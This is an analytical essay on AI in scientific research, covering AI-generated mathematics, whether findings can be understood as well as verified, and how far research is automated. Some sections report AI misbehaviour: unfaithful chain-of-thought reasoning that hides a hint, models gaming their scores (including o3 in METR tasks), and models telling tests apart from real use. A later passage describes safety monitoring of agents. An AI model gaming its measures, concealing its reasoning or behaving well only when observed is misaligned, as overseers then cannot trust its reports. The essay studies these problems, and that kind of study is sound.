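A repeat of one project with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5, so their results don't show the limits of what the latest models can do. The clearest progress since then has been in mathematics, where a computer can check many of the answers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of its model Astra. Finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's prices. People then used the model to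 prepare the manuscripts, and the model wrote a formal proof of each result for Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

If AI systems keep improving, their interpretations may become at least as reliable as those of good scientists. Mathematicians got some idea of what that would be like from the four-colour theorem, which they could be sure was true without understanding why.

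On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not release the prompts.

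It is therefore hard to tell who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model might have posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer a question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wanted the company to also publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, mathematicians can't tell what kinds of problem it can't solve or how often it succeeds. Dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems gives a success rate of about 9 per cent, but the real rate could be higher if OpenAI left out correct answers it found unimportant.

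Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean. If each group has one main result, that is around 156 out of 372. People have to check the other results by reading them. Within a day of releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, assumptions and citations.

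Even a formal proof may not help a reader understand the paper it accompanies. In September, the same model had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, with a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the two did not match. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean proof probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who worked through the paper would learn a different argument from the one the computer had checked.

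Mathematicians have made uneven progress in absorbing this work. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on a favourite problem. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, but Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that those he looked at cited other people's work better than before. At a meeting in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that AI companies were producing papers that were almost impossible for people to understand. Three days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its model had proved an important part of another famous problem, on Yang–Mills theory in physics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

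Mathematicians had more success understanding an earlier result from Astra. They traced its key step to ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019, according to Scientific American. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, posted a summary for other mathematicians and called the argument "creative and at the same time elementary". So people can come to understand a machine's proof after it is produced, but it helps to have someone available who has already worked on the ideas behind it.

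ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI called the October release the start of a process and said people needed time to fit the work into existing mathematics. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help them do this.

### Understanding and direction

Heidari and Mohseni discuss the October release as an example of findings that may be verified but not understood. A finding is verified once someone has checked it by methods the scientific community accepts, such as replication or a formal proof. It is understood only if people in that community can also explain, defend and contest it. For a proof, they want people to be able to identify its key ideas, criticise it, and reproduce the argument and extend it to new problems without the machine.

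They propose two separate requirements for handing a task to AI. *Human understanding* means that the community can still understand and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so. *Human direction* means that accountable people still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for human ends.

Science could meet the requirement that people direct research without meeting the requirement that they understand its results, or the reverse. A health ministry might ask an AI system for a vaccine and receive one that works but that nobody can explain. Mathematicians might thoroughly understand a proof of a theorem that a model proposed and a company selected, but have had no say in what the model worked on.

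Heidari and Mohseni would keep people in charge of the direction of research even if an AI system could predict perfectly what people want. They compare this to an election, where a perfect forecast would not replace the vote because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting. Scientists and funders currently choose most research questions with little input from the people affected, but Heidari and Mohseni take this as a reason to involve more people.

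Heidari and Mohseni do not expect people to understand every result that AI finds. If AI verified 1,000 theorems a year and mathematicians came to understand 100 of them, 4,500 would still be waiting to be understood after five years. They want papers to state whether anyone can explain an AI-found result, and whether the papers' own arguments rely on results that nobody can explain. Researchers would then try first to understand the findings whose failure would do serious harm, or on which much other work depends. The sign error in October is a small example, since two other manuscripts failed because of it.

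Heidari and Mohseni advise researchers to form their own view of the results before asking an AI for one. They cite an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestions were right, but only 46 per cent when they were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Heidari and Mohseni treat forming a view first as good practice rather than a requirement, because nobody can see whether a scientist thought about her data before consulting a chatbot. They instead require a named researcher who can defend the conclusion without AI, which is easier to check.

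### Ether and lithium

The sceptic can still object that science has always lost understanding and has coped. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the understanding used to pass to other people. They also argue that understanding is a matter of degree, so the question is whether a practice increases or reduces people's ability to explain and contest what they rely on.

Doctors used general anaesthesia and lithium for decades without knowing how they worked. These cases test whether people can safely use a finding they cannot explain. That is slightly different from losing an understanding, which nobody had of ether in the first place, so the cases help the sceptic less than they seem to.

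People can often use something and study its risks before they know how it works. The dentist William Morton demonstrated ether anaesthesia in Boston in 1846, and doctors quickly learned to use it. John Snow, an English doctor, measured how temperature affected the amount of vapour a patient inhaled, and described the stages by which people lost consciousness. When healthy patients began to die under chloroform, a newer anaesthetic, doctors investigated the deaths and some went back to ether. They did all this without knowing what either substance did to the brain.

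Lithium treatment for mania, which is still in use, began with a mistaken interpretation. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected, wrongly, that a toxic substance in patients' urine caused mania. While testing this idea, he injected guinea pigs with lithium compounds and they became calm, perhaps because the lithium had made them ill. He then tried it on patients and reported in 1949 that it worked.

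In 1968 two psychiatrists in London, Barry Blackwell and Michael Shepherd, argued that lithium's power to prevent relapses was a myth. Danish researchers responded with a trial in which some patients stayed on lithium while others were switched to a placebo without knowing it. Within five months, about half of those on the placebo had relapsed, but none of those on lithium had. Nobody on either side knew how lithium worked, but they could still challenge and test the claim that it prevented relapses.

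So the sceptic is right that people can find and correct mistakes without knowing the mechanism. Heidari and Mohseni go too far in writing that a society able to act on the world without understanding it cannot recognise its own mistakes. People can recognise a mistake when its effects are obvious, such as a patient's death on the operating table.

But the doctors knew which doses of ether and lithium were safe and how to run a fair comparison. They also knew that the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, so they could foresee that a low-salt diet might raise a patient's blood lithium to a dangerous level. In Heidari and Mohseni's terms, they lacked part of the explanation but could still assess the treatments critically, and had kept the skills to do so without help. A vaccine that people could neither test nor modify without AI would be very different, but Heidari and Mohseni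 would also label it "verified but not understood". The labels would be more useful if they recorded both whether people could explain a finding and what they could still do with it.

Heidari and Mohseni would allow doctors to use an unexplained treatment that had passed clinical trials while researchers looked for the explanation. This deals with the sceptic's examples, provided people can still run the trials and interpret the results. If AI systems also designed and interpreted the trials, perhaps nobody would be qualified to take part in a dispute like the one over lithium.

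### Feeling that one understands

A scientific community may not notice that it has stopped understanding its results. Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, make this argument in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They describe three ways in which AI could mislead scientists about how much they know:

- An *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which scientists believe that they understand something better than they do.
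- An *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which they believe that they are considering every testable hypothesis, but are considering only those that AI tools can test.
- An *illusion of objectivity*, in which they believe that an AI tool has no point of view, or represents every point of view.

The best evidence is for the illusion of explanatory depth, and much of it is older than current AI. In a study published in 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets, and then to explain step by step how each one worked. After trying to explain, people rated their understanding lower.

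Other people's knowledge can have a similar effect. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about invented phenomena, such as a rock that glowed. People who heard that scientists could explain the phenomenon claimed to understand it better, though they had learned nothing about the explanation. The effect disappeared when people heard that the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. This suggests that people confuse being able to look something up with knowing it, and an AI system that is always available could encourage this confusion.

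In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes and colleagues had people solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. The participants did better than people who had taken the test without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Heidari and Mohseni also cite a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who used AI while learning a new software library understood it less well afterwards and did not save a significant amount of time.

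None of these experiments tested experienced scientists working in their own fields, who may be better judges of what they know. There is no such direct evidence for the other two illusions. Hao and colleagues found that papers that use AI cover a narrower range of topics, which is consistent with an illusion of exploratory breadth but does not show what the scientists thought they were exploring.

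AI may create a new problem even though, as the sceptic could point out, people already overestimated how well they understood zips. An engineer can correct someone who is wrong about a zip. Jeannot fears that AI may produce theories that predict experiments very well but that no human mind can comprehend, so nobody could correct a misunderstanding of them. He compares scientists to chess players who trust a computer's move because the computer wins.

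The chess example is more hopeful than he suggests. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions that called for the same ideas. But these grandmasters were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had first selected ideas that seemed teachable.

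Rozenblit and Keil's experiment suggests a simple way to test whether scientists understand an AI's interpretation they have accepted, which is to have them explain it aloud to someone who can ask questions. Heidari and Mohseni want universities to examine doctoral students in much this way. The scientists would have to do it without the AI, because it could easily write a clear explanation for them, and reading one may make people feel they could have produced it themselves.

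## Is AI an instrument, an expert or neither?

People often have good grounds for accepting a conclusion they can't explain. A doctor can trust a thermometer without knowing why mercury expands, and a physicist can accept a mathematician's theorem without following the proof. Duede argues that neither kind of trust carries over to deep learning, the method developers use to train large neural networks. He still thinks scientists are often right to rely on these networks, and he wants to know what justifies that reliance.

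Duede considers four reasons scientists might rely on a neural network. It might have a good track record, a physical process might tie its output to the world, it might apply known principles, or it might have good reasons, as an expert does. He rejects all four and concludes that deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which may come from studying trained networks by experiment. He was writing in 2022 about networks that classify and predict. AI systems now also write out their reasoning, so his argument needs testing again.

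### A good record on its own

Developers test a network on examples held out from its training. Duede accepts that a good score is some evidence of reliability, but only for cases like those in the test. Training can produce many networks that score equally well but behave differently in use. Developers can't rule out the bad ones beforehand because nobody can tell what rule each network has learned. In many fields, extreme cases are also far more common than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test misses many of them.

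In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the images from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from another. A network could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from, and the hospital was a useful clue to whether the patient had pneumonia. In three out of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from hospitals they had not been trained on.

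*Does the no miracles argument apply to AI?* defends judging AI by its track record, using an argument that philosophers have long made about scientific theories. If a theory were not roughly true, its successful predictions would be a miracle. By the same reasoning, the paper argues, AlphaFold2's success suggests that it accurately represents important facts about proteins. But a network that classifies chest images can succeed by recognising which hospital they came from, which requires neither a miracle nor much representation of lungs. The argument is stronger when the tests vary so much that no shortcut would pass them all.

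Duede is therefore right about a bare record, though scientists seldom have only that, as Durán's other supports for reliability show.

### Physical causes and known principles

Duede next argues that a network's output isn't directly caused by something in the world, as a Geiger counter's click is caused by radiation. An image classifier attached to a microscope is a weak counterexample. The specimen scatters light onto a sensor, and the sensor's readings determine the classifier's answer, but this physical chain supplies only the readings. Whether the answer is correct given those readings depends on the mathematical function the network has learned, which a person could in principle calculate on paper. A language model that works mostly from text is an even weaker counterexample.

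Simulations and trained neural networks both run on mathematics, but people choose the principles a simulation applies and know when those principles hold. They know the arithmetic in each layer of a trained network, but not what principles, if any, the network as a whole embodies. In 2022, most tools for looking inside networks showed only which parts of an input affected a particular output, and Duede notes that even those results were fragile.

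This is the most dated step in Duede's argument. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. People can state and test a rule like that, but nobody can yet state such rules for most of what a research agent does, such as judging hypotheses. Duede's conclusion therefore still largely holds.

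The researchers also asked the model how it had done the sum. Its answer described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

### Are the written reasons the real ones?

A physicist who accepts a mathematician's theorem may know only that the mathematician has a good reputation and that the proof passed peer review. Duede says these are good grounds for accepting the theorem only because somebody has examined the proof itself. He is willing to suppose that networks have reasons too, but thinks nobody can examine them. Many AI systems now write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Readers can examine those steps, but the steps may not be what produced the answer.

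*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the difference with a simple diagram. Let *P* be the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, the prompt affects the answer through the written steps:

*P* → *C* → *A*

If the model's written reasoning is unfaithful, some of the influence goes directly from *P* to *A*. For example, a model might change its answer to a chemistry question because of a note hinting that the answer is B, then write a page of chemistry that never mentions the note. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in 2025. When models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Newer models may do better or worse.

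Researchers have other ways to check whether a model's answer depends on its stated reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes three that Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. They asked for an answer without any reasoning, inserted a mistake into the reasoning, or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after a crucial step is changed to include a mistake, that step probably had little effect on the answer. *Position* (2026) describes a test that changes whatever the chain of thought presents as decisive, to see whether the answer changes as it should. The paper also suggests training models to pass such tests.

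Evidence on whether models' written reasoning is faithful to how they reach their answers is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to get the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness can disagree about the same data. Papers also differ in how they summarize the work of Lanham's team. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that the team found larger models generally more faithful, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that it found them less faithful, which matches the original paper's results on most tasks.

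Another approach compares the written steps with what happens inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) finds signs of faithfulness in how content moves through the network's layers rather than at any single layer. This may eventually provide a useful check, but for now scientists have to judge an agent's report mostly by its text.

For some purposes this doesn't matter. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because of the evidence for it. Koskinen makes the general point that the public justification for a scientific claim need not resemble the thinking that led to it. A formal proof is equally good whatever caused a model to write it. Duede's elimination has a gap here, because people can now examine a complete set of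 reasons from an AI system. But they end up trusting the proof itself, and could trust it just as much if it came from a stranger.

Unlike readers of a formal proof, readers of most research reports rely on the writer to tell them what else happened. Suppose an agent tries 40 independent analyses on data that contain only noise, and each has a 5 per cent chance of finding a false effect. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the agent reports only that one, with a sensible explanation of why it chose the method, every sentence about the analysis may be true even though the conclusion is worthless. A reader who knew that the agent chose the analysis because it found an effect would reject the conclusion.

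*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that persuasive reasoning can lead people to treat a model as a trustworthy partner when they shouldn't. It asks only for a correct, simplified account of what caused the model's answer, not a record of every calculation. Human scientists often fail to give such an account too, but their colleagues can hold them responsible for misleading reports.

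### Who answers for an opaque instrument?

Koskinen thinks AI lacks this responsibility. She distinguishes trusting a colleague, who can betray us, from relying on a rope, which can only disappoint us. Scientists can still trust the people behind an instrument, as we trust a bridge's engineers when we cross it. On her account, scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as some trustworthy, accountable person understands it.

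For many neural networks, nobody, not even a developer, knows enough about the network to warn a scientist of the mistakes it might make. Koskinen gives the example of a small, brightly patterned sticker that researchers designed to confuse image classifiers. When the sticker appeared in a photograph, the classifiers labelled the image a toaster, whatever else was there. A scientist would notice if a program labelled a seagull a toaster, but she might miss a subtler mistake.

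The scientist and the program might count as a single agent, with the scientist taking responsibility for both. Some philosophers say something similar about people who use notebooks to remember things. Koskinen doubts that this would help, because the scientist would be answering for a part of herself that neither she nor anyone she trusts could explain. If the program is instead separate from the scientist, it becomes what Koskinen calls a *quasi-agent*, which scientists depend on much as they depend on a colleague but cannot hold responsible.

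Her rule would have ruled out Galileo's telescope, which nobody understood either. The rule is more convincing where an instrument's output depends on value judgements. A program that looks for tumours has to balance missed cancers against false alarms, and patients can reasonably expect somebody to understand how it does this and to defend the balance.

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that people can take responsibility for something if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably, even if they don't understand all of its inner workings. Parents commonly have to answer for the damage their three-year-old does, although they don't know what is going on in the child's brain. Scientists don't fully understand their own brains either, so on Koskinen's standard they could not take responsibility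 for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let AI companies excuse themselves by saying that nobody is fully responsible for a system that nobody understands.

Peters is right about the companies, but the example of the child confuses compensating for a mistake with vouching for a claim. A parent might pay for a broken window but not vouch for the child's account of who broke it. Scientists need somebody to vouch for an AI system's output, and compensation for a mistake would not make that output more believable. Peters's condition that developers keep the system reliable addresses this, but it assumes that they can. That assumption is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, but much less safe for an agent that works for days and writes its own code.

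### What AlphaFold2 shows

Ortmann's reply in *Of opaque oracles* relies on a real case, the AI system AlphaFold2. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. By 2020, laboratories had worked out about 170,000 of these structures through slow, expensive experiments. The company DeepMind used such structures to train AlphaFold2 to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Nobody knows a general principle for deriving the shape from the sequence, and if the network has found one, nobody can extract it.

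Biologists had a good way to test AlphaFold2, because its developers could not have trained it on the answers and did not score its predictions themselves. In a contest held every two years, organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined but not yet made public. The organisers score the predictions from 0 to 100, and regard about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. In 2020 AlphaFold2's median score was about 92.

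Ortmann concludes that tests like these, when done by people scientists can trust, are enough to justify relying on a network in the context the tests cover. This seems a good answer to Koskinen.

The tests do not show whether an individual prediction is right. Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that most scientists who use AlphaFold take its structures at face value. In drug research, they may use a structure to design molecules before doing any experiments, and those experiments then test the molecules rather than the structure. She imagines a "science guru" with a good record of predicting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and argues that the record alone would not make the guru's next prediction scientific knowledge. She still thinks that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, but only because she accepts that scientific knowledge can include things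 no human being has any way to access.

Researchers who only want a promising place to start may not need to settle that question, but they do need to know how often the predictions are wrong. Biologists can check them against the new structures that laboratories keep determining. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold2's predictions with experimental data. Even the predictions with the highest confidence scores had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures, and about a tenth of them had errors serious enough to make them useless for detailed work such as drug design. The researchers recommended treating predictions as hypotheses, as many structural biologists may already do. AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog critical of AI companies' claims, cites a survey in which only 6 per cent of respondents said they usually or always trusted AlphaFold's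 results.

A good record also applies only to a particular program doing a particular job. AlphaFold 3 is designed to predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. The blogger couteiral argues in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that scientists cannot trust it as they trust AlphaFold2, because it tends to repeat structures from its training data and makes egregious mistakes.

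A sceptic can fairly count AlphaFold2 as another instrument, but it is a poor precedent for a system that answers open questions. AlphaFold2 answers one kind of question in a fixed form, and a laboratory can measure the error in each answer, so success with many proteins is some evidence that it will succeed with the next. An AI research agent might have to explain why a disease becomes rarer with age, then suggest why an alloy cracks. Developers could test it on questions that scientists have already answered, as the Imperial biologists did with Co-Scientist, but success on those is weaker evidence about questions that nobody has been able to answer.

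### What 1,000 clean tests prove

Even a perfect record says less than people might expect. Suppose that a system has passed 1,000 independent tests without a failure, and let *p* be its true failure rate. The chance of such a record is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

If *p* were 1 per cent, that chance would be about 0.004 per cent, so we can safely rule that out. If *p* were 0.1 per cent, it would be about 37 per cent, so we cannot rule that out at all. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we set the expression equal to 5 per cent and solve it:

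*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a system passes 1,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. If the system then made 200 million predictions, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent would mean 600,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

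The calculation assumes that later cases resemble the tests. Suppose 2 per cent of real cases are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, and the system gets half of these wrong. Its failure rate will then be at least 1 per cent, more than three times the calculated limit. Running another million tests of the old kind would make the calculated limit much lower without revealing the problem. Protein predictors face this risk because some proteins are much harder to study in the laboratory than others, so the known structures are not a random sample.

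It also assumes that the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it. This is hardly a concern with a thermometer, because mercury expands by the same amount in a calibration laboratory and in a patient's mouth. AlphaFold2 is almost as safe in this respect, because its input is a sequence of amino acids, which contains no sign of whether anyone will check the answer.

Machines without AI can also violate this second assumption. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and turn up their pollution controls during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. They had an excellent record in the laboratory, and more laboratory tests would have strengthened that record without revealing the problem. The difference emerged after researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

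### Agents that game their measure

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the cheating into the software, but AI systems can learn to game a measure without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever raises the score. Dharna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a household robot that earns points for reducing visible clutter, which it could do by tidying up or by pushing everything under the table. Their real cases include a program that sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to fake success.

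This problem persists in the large general models behind today's agents, and Dharna and colleagues argue that the models' abilities can make it worse. Most of the cases in the collection come directly from the researchers involved, who were usually trying to do something else. The collection is therefore good evidence that gaming happens even when nobody is trying to provoke it, but 26 anecdotes cannot show how often it happens.

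In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 gamed the scoring in about 30 per cent of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 found and submitted the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. The rate comes from an older model and a few tasks, so it is not an estimate for AI agents in general.

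Gaming makes a track record misleading in two ways. First, if the scorer misses it, a failure is recorded as a success, so the 1,000 tests recorded as clean would include failures. Second, an agent that can tell when it is being scored may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. Like AlphaFold2, the agent applies a fixed function to its input, but its input includes instructions, files and other clues about the situation. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models records of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Given one of each, the best model could pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. This shows that the model can often tell the two apart, but not that it would act on the difference.

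Suppose an agent recognises 90 per cent of tests and always does those properly, but cuts corners on 5 per cent of everything else. It will then cut corners on 0.5 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real work. The agent could have learned that careful work is rewarded when a task looks like a test, without having any wish to deceive.

Some researchers would put such agents in a category of their own. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an *epistemic AI agent* as one that pursues knowledge without sustained human input and changes what other people know. They leave open whether it has beliefs. They would base trust in it on proven competence, on whether people can show its claims to be false, and on intellectually virtuous behaviour. This fits Duede's conclusion that AI is neither an instrument nor an expert, but the problem with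 testing remains, since an agent could also behave virtuously mainly when it is being observed.

Checking an agent's real work after it has finished would help, much as driving the cars did. If a laboratory picked 300 of the agent's ordinary results at random and found no errors, it could put the failure rate for that kind of work below about 1 per cent. The agent could not tell in advance which results the laboratory would pick. But the laboratory would need people who could recognise a wrong answer without the agent's help, and for an open question that might take them as long as doing the research themselves.

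## Does research still need human researchers?

Laboratories still need people who can tell when an AI agent's answer is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of people's influence to being needed, so their argument depends heavily on one of the five human roles, that of supplying labour research cannot do without. Earlier machines took over many research jobs, but research as a whole still needed people.

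### The women who worked as computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living. The Harvard College Observatory employed more than 80 women for this and related work under Edward Pickering, its director from 1877 to 1919. They examined photographs of the sky on glass plates, measured the stars' positions and brightness, and did the arithmetic to turn the measurements into catalogues.

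Henrietta Leavitt, one of these women, compared plates from different nights to find stars whose brightness varied. She noticed that, among stars of a certain type, the brighter ones took longer to complete a cycle. Astronomers could then use the length of a star's cycle to work out its true brightness, and compare that with how bright it looked to find its distance. In the 1920s Edwin Hubble used this method to show that Andromeda is a separate galaxy.

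Electronic computers began to take over arithmetic from human computers in the 1940s, and within about thirty years the occupation had almost disappeared. Some of the women who did this work moved to new jobs. Dorothy Vaughan, who had supervised a group of Black women computers at what became NASA's Langley Research Center, learned the programming language Fortran and taught it to her colleagues.

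Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort in the United States had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while economic progress per unit of effort had fallen 41-fold. To keep doubling the number of components on a computer chip at the usual rate, the industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Scientists had much better tools, but the remaining problems were harder.

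Bloom and colleagues calculated these figures by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, not the number actually employed. Their measure would keep rising even if a company spent its whole research budget on chips. But the actual number of researchers has risen too. UNESCO's 2021 science report put the world total at the equivalent of nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018, about 14 per cent more than in 2014.

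### Why one slow step keeps people busy

A formula from computer engineering helps to explain how machines could do more of the work without making researchers unnecessary. Engineers call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument behind it in 1967. Suppose that a machine takes over a share *a* of a project, measured by the time it used to take, and does that part *s* times as fast. If people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project speeds up by

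1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

If a machine takes over 90 per cent of a project that used to need 1,000 hours of work, and does it 100 times as fast, those 900 hours shrink to nine. People still need 100 hours for their part, so the project takes 109 hours. That is about nine times faster than before, and people account for 92 per cent of the time. Even an infinitely fast machine could make the project only ten times faster. The table shows how the same project changes as the machine's share grows.

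| Share automated | Overall speed-up | Human hours per project | People's share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 500 | 99% |
| 90% | 9 | 100 | 92% |
| 99% | 50 | 10 | 50% |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1 | 9% |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0% |

People can therefore remain the slowest part of a project until machines do nearly all of it. Whether they keep their jobs also depends on the demand for research. If machines do 90 per cent of the work on each project, a laboratory needs to run ten times as many projects to keep all its staff busy, and at 99 per cent it needs 100 times as many. If machines did all the work, extra projects would create none for people.

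Human computers reached the bottom row of the table when machines took over all their arithmetic. Their jobs did not come back, even though the amount of calculation grew enormously. People still found work in science because it had other tasks for them, such as programming. If AI becomes better than people at those tasks too, displaced researchers will have no other scientific work to move into.

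The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that people do whatever the machine does not. But in much of science, the remaining time is spent waiting, so research could remain slow even if it needed no human researchers. Yeast takes hours to grow no matter how capable the robot is, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

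A person can also strongly influence research while spending little time on it. Leavitt's work was indispensable to the study of variable stars, but Pickering decided what she worked on. He moved her to the routine measurement of star brightness, a decision that took him far less time to make than it took her to carry out. Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin, a later Harvard astronomer, thought the move had probably set back the study of variable stars by decades.

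The tasks that people keep longest might give them little say in the research. *Automating the Practice of Science* (Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that make a research task hard to automate: poor or scattered information, too many possibilities to search, the need for advanced robotics, and a goal that depends on personal judgement. Someone who does the fourth kind of task may help choose the research question, but a technician who places electrodes in a brain because no robot can do it may not know what the experiment is for. She could still stop the experiment by refusing to do the work, unless the laboratory could easily replace her.

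### How much of AI research is automated

AI developers have been trying to automate their own research, which needs no robots because the experiments are mostly computer programs. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist, which uses language models to carry out every stage of a machine-learning study. It proposes an idea, searches for similar papers, edits the code, runs the experiments, writes a paper and reviews it. Its developers put the cost at about $15 a paper.

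The first version of Sakana AI's AI Scientist needed people to supply working code to start from. Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it and found that about 42 per cent of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and that it labelled well-known ideas as new. A second version no longer needed the starting code. In 2025 its developers sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, with the organisers' permission. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as agreed. They had picked the three papers themselves from a larger set, and workshops have lower standards than the main conference.

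Software could already attempt every step of research, but it was still far from doing every step well enough. The newer agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering, but reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced measurements that the company hopes will help the public follow this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that its index uses the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (AI plays no part) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

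By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent. None of the work had reached AL5, the level at which a system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution by itself.

The growth is very fast, but 26 per cent is still far from full automation. If Claude did that part instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the overall speed-up by the formula would be only about 1.35 times. People also supervise the work that Claude leads.

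People cannot look closely at much of what AI agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Each week, one of the company's safety monitors sends about 100,000 records of their activity for further automated review, and people see about 50 of those records.

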